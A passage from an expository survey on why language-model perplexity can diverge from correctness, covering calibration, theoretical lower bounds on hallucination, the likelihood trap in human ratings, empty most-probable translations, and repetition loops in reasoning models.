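A model that is right 50 percent of the time, no better than a coin flip, with a confidence of 60 percent has a score of −0.5 ln 0.6 − 0.5 ln 0.4 = 0.714. A second model that is right 70 percent of the time with a confidence of 90 percent scores −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.765. Lower is better, so a developer who chose by perplexity would pick the less accurate model. At 90 percent confidence, a model needs an accuracy of about 72 percent to match the first model's score. Veličković and colleagues plot these break-even accuracies as curves of equal perplexity. As confidence approaches 100 percent, so does the required accuracy, because a single mistake made with complete certainty makes the score infinite.

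The second model loses because it is overconfident. With the same answers and a confidence of 70 percent, it would score 0.611 and win easily. A temperature of about 2.6 would reduce its confidence to that level without changing which answer the model ranks first.

Underconfidence can also make perplexity favour the less accurate model. A model with 90 percent accuracy and 60 percent confidence scores 0.551, while one with 80 percent accuracy and 80 percent confidence gets a better score of 0.500. So a gap in perplexity between two models may reflect how well their confidence matches their accuracy, rather than which of them is right more often.

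Real models are more confident on some questions than on others, so the curves show that wrong rankings are possible but not how common they are. In a small experiment on whether bitstrings contain an odd number of ones, perplexity tracked accuracy well on strings of familiar length but not on much longer strings.

### Generating valid text and recognising it

The results so far show that a model can have low perplexity and still make errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* goes further, arguing that the usual training objective makes some errors unavoidable. The argument links writing valid statements to telling them apart from invalid ones. If the available data give no way to tell them apart, a model trained to match human text will also write some invalid statements.

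Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and suppose that the training text contains only valid statements. Now set a sorting test in which half of the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly from E. The language model can take this test if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

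error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that the model generates a statement in E. Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them. This δ is unrelated to the one in the continuity theorem.

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much. Below the threshold, the sorting mistakes are valid statements to which the model gives too little probability, at most 1/|E| each. The model's total probability in this region must match the training text's to within δ. The valid statements there have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|,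 so the rest must go to errors.

Ordinary pretraining should make δ small. If δ were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some constant and rescaling would lower the loss, and a flexible network can learn to make that adjustment during training. But a small δ does not mean the model is good, because a model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

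Sorting can fail because the facts are missing from the data or because the model is too weak. For example, an old-fashioned model that uses only the previous two words can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". It must give "her mind" the same probability after both prompts, and likewise "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time across the two prompts.

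### Facts that appear once in training

Birthdays are a good example of missing facts, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Suppose every person's birthday is equally likely to be any of 365 dates, the training text is always right, and questions about people come up as often as they do in that text. Let N be the number of birthday statements in the training text, and let s be the share of them that concern people whose birthday appears exactly once. Then with a probability of at least 99 percent,

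error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million birthday statements and s at 20 percent, the second term is about 0.5 percent and the third about 1.5 percent, so a model with δ = 0 must give a wrong date at least 18 percent of the time. With a million statements the minimum falls to about 8 percent, and with ten thousand the formula gives no minimum above zero.

The model may remember everyone the training text mentions only once. These people matter because they indicate how many others the text left out. If a fifth of the statements are about someone mentioned only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that the next person to come up will be new. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The model has no information about a person who never appeared in the text, so any date it gives for them will be wrong 364 times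 out of 365.

The bound is nearly the best possible. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes an algorithm that memorises every birthday it has seen and picks a date at random for everyone else, and its error rate is close to s. If the training text always gives a date, this algorithm assigns a probability of 1 to the birthdays it knows and 1/365 to each guess. A user who could see these probabilities would know exactly which answers to distrust, even though the algorithm cannot avoid errors.

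The theory also helps explain why false statements can be fluent. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later account of this work, contrasts one-off details with regularities such as grammar, which recur throughout the training text and don't lead to unavoidable errors.

An earlier theorem had already linked once-seen facts to error. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered a model that writes without a prompt, after training on n accurate documents with at most one arbitrary fact each. They assumed that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true, and proved that with a probability of at least 99 percent,

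hallucination rate ≥ s − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is a post about who had a tuna sandwich for lunch, where and why. If half of such facts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. References to books and articles usually appear many times, so the theorem gives no reason to expect models to invent them, although models were notorious for doing so. The theorem also doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer. They suggest that limited model capacity may explain some of these other errors.

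Miao and Kearns have since tested this link in simulations, cited in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), and found that changing the share of novel facts in the training set changed the hallucination rate as the theorem predicts.

### Abstaining, and objections to the bounds

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, not for all language models as several writers have claimed. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinating entirely by correctly answering the questions they cover and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

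The theorem allows this because such a program is miscalibrated. In the birthday example, suppose that 20 percent of questions concern people missing from the training text. A model that answers "I don't know" to all of those gives that response far more often than the training text does, which makes δ equal to 0.2. The minimum error rate is then about 0.2 − 0.2, or zero. Further training can move a model towards this behaviour, but the model then matches human text less closely and so has a higher perplexity on it.

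Developers may have little incentive to make that trade. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten influential benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is the real cause of errors. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and true ones are rare, almost all of the model's new statements will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops making new statements. Abstaining meets this condition if "I don't know" counts as an acceptable statement from the training data.

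They also found a gap in the earlier theorem. Without an extra assumption about the probabilities of unseen statements, its minimum hallucination rate eventually falls to zero as the training set grows, so the theorem doesn't rule out eliminating hallucination with enough data. Das and Srivastava closed this gap by proving minimums that depend on the innovation rate instead of the amount of data.

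The conclusion depends on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, since a model that has learned to add can write a correct sum it has never seen. The framework also defines a "fact" as anything the source of the training data could have produced. For a model trained on Wikipedia, Wikipedia's errors therefore count as facts, and a true statement that Wikipedia never makes counts as a hallucination.

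### From existence to frequency

Existence proofs don't show how common the errors are. Suppose a model can confidently copy one string of 1,000 bits, and continuity makes it fail on every other string that differs from it in up to ten places. There are about 10²³ such strings, but they make up fewer than one in 10²⁷⁷ of all 1,000-bit strings, so a random string would essentially never be one of them. The theorem applies equally to people's documents, but these are far from random, and someone comparing two versions of a contract might run into near-copies all the time.

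*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies error rates in the abstract. It considers an algorithm that sees examples from an unknown set of valid strings and has to produce new ones. Its main result is that tolerating a higher error rate allows algorithms to handle collections of sets that they otherwise could not. These are long-run rates for idealised algorithms, so they are not estimates for any chatbot.

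The birthday theorem gives only a minimum error rate, and a minimum of 18 percent is consistent with an actual rate of 20 percent or 80 percent. To apply the theorem to a real model, we would need to know δ and the share of once-seen facts in its training data, which outsiders can rarely inspect. The theorem also weights questions by how often they occur in the training text. A chatbot's error rate could therefore be far below the minimum if its users mostly ask about celebrities, or far above it if they ask about their own relatives.

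## Human ratings of generated text and the likelihood trap

Proofs can show that a model with low perplexity may write badly, but not how good its likelier outputs usually are. To find out, researchers generated text at different levels of probability and asked people to rate it. The original experiments, from 2019 to 2022, used GPT-2 and the translation systems of the time. People mostly preferred likelier text up to a point, but the very likeliest outputs tended to be repetitive, and some contained no text.

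### Loops in the most probable text

*Degeneration* is bland, incoherent or endlessly repetitive output, which is especially common when a decoder seeks the most probable text. For example, Holtzman and colleagues obtained looping samples from GPT-2 Large with beam search. Beam search examines few candidates, but a more thorough search for probable text would not lead to human text, which is far less probable under the model than the loops are. On the prompt about English-speaking unicorns, a beam of 64 or more made GPT-2 stop immediately after the prompt. Wider beams looped less often, largely because their outputs were shorter.

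The loops also reinforce themselves. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rose each time it was repeated. This happened for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, regardless of length and whether they came from human text or random sampling. A greedy decoder in such a loop becomes less and less likely to leave it, and the perplexity of its output keeps falling. Plain sampling can escape more easily. If each token of the loop has a probability of 0.98, a sampler has only a 55 percent chance of following it for another 30 tokens.

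Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, counted repeated n-grams (short sequences of tokens) in the output of a transformer they had trained on Wikipedia articles. Repeats made up 43 percent of the n-grams in its greedy output, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. The model repeated words too often even when predicting only the next word of a real article. Its top prediction had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the true next word.

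Welleck and colleagues blamed repetition on the training objective, which rewards good probabilities for single tokens regardless of what happens when a decoder strings the top choices together. They added a penalty of −log(1 − p) for unwanted tokens, where p is the model's probability for the token. In one version, the model wrote continuations during training, and the penalty applied to any token that was part of a repeated n-gram. This reduced the share of repeated four-token sequences under beam search from 52.3 percent to 1.9 percent, while perplexity on real articles barely changed, from 25.64 to 25.42. Two models can therefore be almost equally good at predicting human text even when half of one model's output is repetition.

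### Ratings across the range of probability

The studies of loops covered mainly the top of the probability range, while a 2020 study of diversity and quality by Zhang and colleagues measured how ratings change across the whole range. They gave a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters the first 20 words of a document and had it write exactly 30 more tokens. The fixed length kept the log-probabilities comparable. They chose 100 continuations with widely differing log-probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

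Average ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell, a pattern Zhang and colleagues named the likelihood trap. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a reasonable continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one that soon began to repeat the prompt word for word had −14. For a prompt about a telephone menu, a jumble of broken names and symbols had −229, a sensible continuation −86 and a repetitive one −23.

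The log-probability of −58.09 applies only to that model and to texts of 30 tokens. Assuming natural logarithms, it corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.9. The two sensible examples have perplexities of about 12 and 18, and the two repetitive ones 1.6 and 2.2. A 60-token text with a perplexity of 6.9 would have a log-probability of about −116, and a different model would assign different probabilities to the same words.

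Plain sampling rarely produces text beyond the turning point. Zhang and colleagues report that this region held less than 0.5 percent of the model's probability, but the share varied between prompts. For some, the cutoff excluded nearly half of the samples, presumably because the prompt left little choice about what came next. Greedy decoding does produce text in this region, since 30 tokens at the perplexity of 1.5 that Holtzman and colleagues measured would have a log-probability of about −12.

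The exact position of the peak is uncertain too. Each point on the published curve averages only five sentences, and the raters often disagreed about the label. They agreed more when comparing two continuations, but even then kappa was about 0.2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Rankings of decoders were more stable. Two separate groups of raters, one working at midnight and the other at noon, reached consistent conclusions.

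Selective sampling, a decoder built by Zhang and colleagues, favours likelier continuations up to the turning point in ratings. It draws a whole continuation by plain sampling, rejects it if its log-probability is above that point, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that increases with its likelihood. Raters liked its output less than that of temperature, top-k or nucleus sampling, which suggests that ratings do not simply follow sequence probability up to the turning point.

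In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired continuations from ordinary decoders with plain samples that had the same total log-probability. Raters clearly preferred continuations sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to the equally likely plain samples, but the results for the other decoders were less clear.

A total log-probability, like an average, can hide a bad token. Thirty tokens with log-probabilities of −2 add up to −60, but so do 29 tokens at −1.6 and one at −13.6, a probability of about one in a million. A low temperature makes such a token very unlikely, whereas selective sampling depends only on the total. The way probability is spread across the text therefore seems to matter to readers, as well as the total.

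### Empty translations

Evidence from translation depends less on taste, because the source sentence limits what counts as a good output and researchers can compare the output with a human translation. They usually do this with BLEU, which scores the output from 0 to 100 based on the words and phrases it shares with the human translation.

Searching more widely for probable translations can make the output worse. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that the best beam size was usually between 30 and 50, and that quality fell beyond this, mainly because the translations became shorter. In other systems the decline began sooner. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) puts the limit at 5 or 10, and *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows an English–German model reaching its best BLEU score at 10. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), widening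 the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered a Russian–English system's score by more than 20 BLEU points, and 37.3 percent of its translations at the wider setting contained no words. Adding a reward for each word, tuned to the wide beam, recovered most of the loss.

Beam search can miss the mode, the single most probable output, even with a beam of 1,000. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search that is guaranteed to find it. A translation's probability can only fall as it gets longer, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the most probable complete one it has found. This is too slow for everyday use, but they used it to find the mode for all 2,169 sentences in an English–German test set.

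The mode, the translation the model rated most probable, was empty for 51.8 percent of the sentences, including almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens. Exact search, which always finds the mode, scored 2.1 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for beam search with a beam of 10. Beam search scored well because it missed the mode for 57.7 percent of the sentences. A stronger model still had empty modes for 25.8 percent of the sentences.

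The probability of an empty translation depends on only one token, the one that ends the text, while every word in a full translation lowers its probability. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives the example of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The model assigned a log-probability of −7.91 to the empty translation and −9.60 to "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." The empty output was about five times as likely as the good one, though plain sampling would produce it only once in about 2,700 attempts.

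Much of the problem in translation therefore comes from length. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were still less than half its length. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on about half of the test set, slightly better than beam search's 37.0. Length cannot explain the likelihood trap in GPT-2, because every continuation had 30 tokens.

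These results are more direct evidence about correctness than ratings of style are. An empty translation conveys nothing of its source, so we can tell it is unfaithful without human raters.

### Why the most probable output is untypical

The mode of a distribution, its most likely outcome, can be very unlike the outcomes that normally occur. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with the expected 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, with a probability of 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰.

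However, there is only one way to get 100 heads, while there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ ways to get exactly 60, with a combined probability of 8 percent. Sequences with between 50 and 70 heads have a combined probability of about 97 percent, so someone who flips the coin 100 times will almost certainly get one of those rather than 100 heads.

The typical sequences also have a total surprise close to the average. This coin's entropy, or average surprise, is 0.673 per flip, which makes 67.3 for 100 flips. A sequence with 60 heads has exactly that surprise. A sequence of 100 heads has a surprise of only 51.1, so it is far more predictable than a typical sequence from this coin.

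Eikema and Aziz (2020) found in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that translation models also spread their probability very widely. They sampled 1,000 translations of each source sentence directly from models that translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. On text like the training data, the distinct translations in these samples covered on average between 16.4 and 57.8 percent of the total probability, depending on the language pair and direction. Coverage was much lower on less familiar text. Eikema and Aziz argue that the mode, the single most probable translation, accounts for so little of the probability that it is "essentially arbitrary".

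Eikema and Aziz also compared the outputs with human translations. Plain samples matched them fairly well in length and word frequencies, but beam-search outputs were usually too short and had a less natural mix of words. They therefore blame the search for the most probable translation more than the models. They suggest sampling many translations and choosing the one with the highest average similarity to the rest, which performed competitively in their tests.

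### The expected information hypothesis

In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) used the coin analogy to propose a testable "expected information hypothesis", that people perceive a text as human-like when its surprise is close to the entropy of natural text. Readers would find a much more surprising text hard to follow and a much less surprising one dull. The analogy is only a guide, because the mathematical theory of typical sequences assumes conditions that neural language models don't meet.

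If the hypothesis is right, the surprise of highly rated texts should cluster around the model's entropy. Meister and colleagues tested this on stories from a version of GPT-2 and news summaries from BART. They generated text with plain sampling and several other decoders, including beam search, top-k and nucleus sampling. Five people rated each text from 0 to 7. For each story prompt or news article, the researchers used 100 plain samples to estimate the model's entropy and the standard deviation of the surprise.

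They then counted how many of the human-written texts and the three best-rated generated texts for each prompt were within one standard deviation of the entropy. The share was significantly higher than for plain samples from the model. Texts inside this range also had significantly better average ratings than those outside it, and badly rated texts tended to be much too predictable.

The experiment mainly tested one side of the prediction. Most of the decoders tend to produce probable text, so fewer than 5 percent of the rated texts were more surprising than the range allowed. Most of the evidence that very surprising text is bad comes from elsewhere, such as the nonsense at −229 in the GPT-2 experiment.

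Being close to the model's entropy is also not enough to make a text good. Plain samples have an average surprise equal to that entropy by definition, yet Zhang and colleagues' raters liked them least. If a model gives too much probability to absurd words, its entropy reflects that error, so a text can contain such words and still be close to the entropy. The hypothesis is more useful for identifying text that is far too predictable than for explaining how to write well.

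### Competing explanations

Typicality explains why the mode may be unusual, but not why it should be a loop or an empty string in particular. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace loops to repetition in the training data. They sorted each of five datasets by how often its texts repeated pairs of words, split it into six parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition, at more than ten times the rate in their training data.

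The parts might have differed in other ways, so Li and colleagues also intervened directly by randomly hiding repeated phrases during training from the model's attention mechanism, which draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. On Wikipedia text, this cut the share of repeated word pairs in greedy output from 47.1 percent to 9.8 percent, compared with 3.6 percent in human text. Hiding the same number of random words reduced it only to 38.3 percent, so the effect depended on hiding repetition specifically.

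Li and colleagues conclude that the training objective is not the main cause of repetition, because their improved model used the same objective. But that model's perplexity on real text rose from 22.0 to 28.3, which suggests that repetition is useful for prediction. An article about generals will keep mentioning generals, and hiding earlier mentions of such topic words made later ones noticeably less probable. Training a model to predict text would therefore encourage it to predict repetition. The explanation based on the data and the one based on the objective may largely describe the same thing.

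Yoshida and colleagues offer a different account, in which even a perfect model can have a terrible mode. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a small share ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead, each good abstract has a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad output has ε/10. Each bad output is therefore more probable than any good abstract unless ε is below about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model would have a bad mode, but plain sampling would produce a bad output only once in a trillion attempts.

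When there are only 20 good answers, as with a short sentence that has few possible translations, the mode stays good until a third of the examples are bad. Open-ended tasks should therefore be more prone to bad modes, and Yoshida and colleagues found signs of this. They computed exact modes for 1,000 prompts with LLaMA-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, and the mode was empty for 70.7 percent of them. Most of the prompts with a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer.

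Seeking the most probable text helps when mistakes are many and varied, but not when they are few and repeated. In another of their examples, each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of containing a spelling error. A randomly sampled story has ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The most probable story has no errors, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not.

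Stahlberg and Byrne, by contrast, regard the empty translations as a serious failure of the model. The mode alone cannot show whether they are right, because a one in 2,700 chance of an empty translation could come from faulty examples in the training data or from the model's own error. Yoshida and colleagues accept that real models are imperfect, but they found that a translation model's most probable outputs of a given length were nearly always fluent and relevant if that length allowed a complete sentence. This makes it hard to argue that high probability itself makes a text bad.

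### What the raters judged

None of the four rating studies asked people to check facts.

| Study | Texts | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Holtzman and colleagues | Continuations of web pages | How typical the text was |
| Welleck and colleagues | Continuations of Wikipedia articles | Which of two texts was more natural |
| Zhang and colleagues | Continuations of news articles | Overall quality |
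| Meister and colleagues | Stories | Fluency and naturalness |
| Meister and colleagues | News summaries | Overall quality, and how well the text summarised the article |

Only the summary raters had to compare a text with its source, and even a summary that covers an article well can get a date wrong. Truth was not an issue for the stories. The news continuations made claims about the world, many of them invented, and a rater could easily call an invented claim well written. In one of Zhang and colleagues' sample tasks, for example, a continuation had Hillary Clinton attacking Donald Trump for leaving the campaign trail because of a terminal illness.

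Low ratings don't imply falsehood either. Text that repeats one true sentence over and over contains no errors, but people would rate it badly. Ratings rise with likelihood and then fall in the likelihood trap, but this doesn't establish that accuracy follows the same pattern.

Holtzman and colleagues' main measure is even further from measuring correctness. Twenty people rated how typical each text was, for 200 texts per decoder. The researchers then tried to tell human text from generated text using only these ratings and the model's probabilities. Decoders scored high if their text was hard to distinguish from human text. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and top-k sampling with k = 40 scored 0.19. Much of that gap could come from the probabilities, because the top-k text had about half the perplexity of human text and would be easy to identify however natural it sounded.

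### Post-trained models

Training on instructions makes degenerate modes less common. Yoshida and colleagues found that the mode was empty for 16 percent of prompts with Alpaca and 7.7 percent with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained on instructions and full responses. Alpaca's mode was sometimes a placeholder for "no output" instead, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

The training text also affects repetition. Li and colleagues found that word pairs repeated at a rate of 47.8 percent in the greedy output of Llama 2, a later base model from Meta. Training it on Alpaca's instruction data, which contains little repetition, reduced this rate to 15.1 percent, while training it on instructions made from Wikipedia text raised it to 54.1 percent. Increasing model size helped less. In the OPT family of models, repetition fell steeply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters but was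 still high at 66 billion.

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied a model trained with human feedback. In this method, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the language model is trained to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original probabilities. If p is the original probability of a text, r its reward and β a constant that controls the strength of the training, the ideal result is a model with probabilities

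q = p × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives log q = log p + r/β − log Z. In a large enough collection of samples, the average of log q is almost constant, for the same reason that 100 coin flips nearly always have about the same surprise. So if the average of log p is higher in one collection than in another, the average reward must be lower. With β = 1, for example, a collection with an average log p of −60 and a reward of 10 would be matched by one with −65 and 15.

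Tan and colleagues tested this on a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using various decoders at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. Individual texts with a higher original probability tended to have a higher reward, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Across whole collections of texts, however, the correlation between average probability and average reward was −0.93. Probability can therefore help a little in picking the better response, even though a decoder setting that makes all responses more likely makes them worse on average.

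The −0.93 is less impressive than it may appear, because the collections were resampled from only 25 combinations of decoder and temperature. The reward is also a network's prediction of which answers people would find helpful. Higher temperatures raised the reward in this experiment but sharply reduced accuracy in Nguyen and colleagues' test of school mathematics. The models and tasks were different, but a setting that raises the reward could still produce fewer correct answers.

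Later researchers, including Zenn and Geiping, scored correctness itself. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), an early attempt, appears to find a likelihood trap for correct answers. The researchers had a language model judge answers to mathematics and common-sense questions, then predicted that all answers above some log-probability threshold were right and the rest were wrong. These predictions became more accurate as the threshold rose to −2.5, levelled off, and got worse above −1.0. The researchers concluded that it is better to use probability to filter out bad answers than to maximise it.

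But the decline above −1.0 would occur even if accuracy always rose with likelihood. A very high threshold labels nearly every answer wrong, including many correct ones, so the predictions get worse. Detecting a likelihood trap would require comparing accuracy across separate probability bands and checking whether it falls in the highest one.

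## Repetition loops in released reasoning models

Training on instructions made repetition less common, but it came back when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens about one mathematics problem. It often restates facts, checks steps and starts again, so it has many chances to fall into a loop. Loops also matter more for correctness in reasoning than in a story or a web page, because a model that repeats itself until it runs out of tokens usually gives no answer.

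### Loop rates on competition mathematics

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often nine open reasoning models loop. They used the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a math competition for US high-school students. For each problem, they generated 20 responses at each of six temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

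Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. These are some of the rates at temperature 0:

| Model | Parameters | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
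| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

Developers make a distilled model by training a small student model on text from a stronger teacher model. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore identify learning errors as a key cause of looping, and the higher looping rates in smaller models also fit this explanation.

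Looping was more common on hard problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the hardest 20 with the easiest 20. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hard problems and 13 percent of its responses to the easy ones. This comparison can't isolate the effect of difficulty, because hard problems probably take longer to work through, which gives a loop more time to start.

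Two Phi-4 reasoning models from Microsoft showed the opposite pattern and looped more on easy problems. This was because they often found the answer and then got stuck repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text," and they reached that stage more often when the problem was easy.

### When the most probable step is a repetition

One AIME problem pairs the letters A to L at random, writes each pair as a two-letter word in alphabetical order, and asks for the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the pairings but then kept restating that each word consists of two letters in order, and never got further. Pipis and colleagues cut the text where the final loop began and had OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher model each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's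 continuations contained a useful insight, compared with one of the student's.

They also proved how training can produce this preference for going over old ground. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the training text takes a useful new step 70 percent of the time and repeats something 30 percent of the time. Repeating is easy to learn because it works the same way in every problem. The useful step depends on the problem. If there are n possible useful steps, all equally common, and the learner can't tell which problem needs which, it has to give the same probabilities everywhere. With p as the share of repetition, q₀ as the learner's probability for repeating and qᵢ as its probability for useful step i, the average loss is

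loss = −p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × Σᵢ ln qᵢ

This is lowest when each probability matches the overall frequency of its step, so q₀ = p and each qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and five useful steps, repeating gets probability 0.3 and each useful step gets 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore repeats, even though the useful steps have a total probability of 0.7. If the learner assigns the same probabilities at the next decision, greedy decoding repeats again. A teacher that could identify the right step would give it probability 0.7, and greedy decoding would choose it.

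In this example, repetition is the most probable continuation because the alternatives split their probability, even though the learner doesn't overestimate repetition. The many good abstracts split their probability in much the same way in Yoshida and colleagues' example of a bad mode. The most probable continuation can therefore be a way of avoiding a step that the model hasn't learned to take. The proof makes the extreme assumption that the learner can't distinguish the useful steps at all, but a learner that distinguishes them poorly would have a milder version of the same problem.

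### A test on star-shaped graphs

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task because nobody can list every possible next step in a real solution. Each puzzle is a graph in which five paths lead from a central root to five end points. The prompt lists the connections, a start node next to the root, and a goal at the end of one path. The model must write a walk from start to goal. Every node except the root has only one way forward, so the only hard step is choosing a path at the root.

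As in the example above, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters on two million such walks. With greedy decoding, the model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.5 percent of puzzles, whereas picking a path at random would have reached it in 20 percent.

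Shortening the paths made the decision at the root learnable. Looping under greedy decoding then disappeared, and accuracy was nearly perfect. In a version of the shorter puzzles with more node labels, reducing the network from twelve layers to one brought the loops back, and the model returned to the start about 53 times per puzzle on average. These experiments are better evidence about causes than the AIME comparisons, because the researchers changed the difficulty and the network size themselves. The experiments don't show how much of the looping in real reasoning models has the same cause.

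### Small errors that recur

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walks picked one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if it was wrong. The model learned to give each path a probability close to 0.2, but it slightly favoured one or two, and the same path ranked first on 80 percent of consecutive visits to the start. Greedy decoding kept entering the same dead ends and solved 44 percent of the puzzles, compared with about 99 percent at the positive temperatures tested.

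The second-ranked path also stayed the same on 60 percent of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding never took it. The model copying its own earlier choices therefore does not fully explain the persistence.

Greedy decoding contributes to these loops at least as much as the learning errors that Pipis and colleagues identify as the cause. A perfect learner would give all five paths the same probability, and a decoder that always broke ties the same way would then loop forever. When the researchers changed the training walks to slightly favour untried paths, greedy accuracy rose to 100 percent.

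OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. Several times, it made a mistake, ran into a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake.

In a third version, a hard decision and a persistent preference together made a failed path the most probable one. The training walks took the right one of the graph's ten paths with a probability of 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with a probability of 0.125. After a failed attempt, a model can identify the path it tried but may still be unable to distinguish between the other nine. Its best estimate is then 0.125 for the failed path and 0.875/9, or about 0.097, for each of the others, so a greedy choice would repeat the failed path. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the model's greedy accuracy of 15 percent.

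### Confidence inside a loop

As with GPT-2, each repetition makes the next one more probable. In both AIME examples, the probability of the top token rose towards 1 once the final loop began. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same abrupt change in two other open reasoning models, whose entropy fell to nearly zero when a loop started.

Perplexity is a very poor measure of confidence in a looping response because the repeated tokens lower it. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning with a perplexity of 2, then 25,000 repeated tokens, each with a probability of 0.999. The whole response has a perplexity of about 1.12 and may contain no answer.

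Duan and colleagues found that the text just before a loop contained unusually many words such as "But" and "Wait", where the model is uncertain how to continue, and sentences that restated the same ideas in new words. They built a detector that uses the model's internal activations. Across eight models, it caught 64 to 76 percent of sentence loops in advance, typically by more than 1,300 tokens, but it also falsely flagged 24 to 34 percent of normal responses.

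Even a better model can get stuck in a loop that a weaker model started. In the divisibility problem, Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher, QwQ-32B, the student's text up to its last loop, and all five of the teacher's greedy continuations got stuck there too. When the teacher continued from an earlier point in the same text, it found the mistake and solved the problem every time.

### What a higher temperature fixes

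Temperature changes how often the decoder picks the repeating step. If a model assigns a probability of 30 percent to repeating and 14 percent to each of five useful steps at a temperature of 1, the decoder will repeat about 90 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.2. But the five useful steps remain equally likely at every temperature, so the right one always gets a fifth of the remaining probability.

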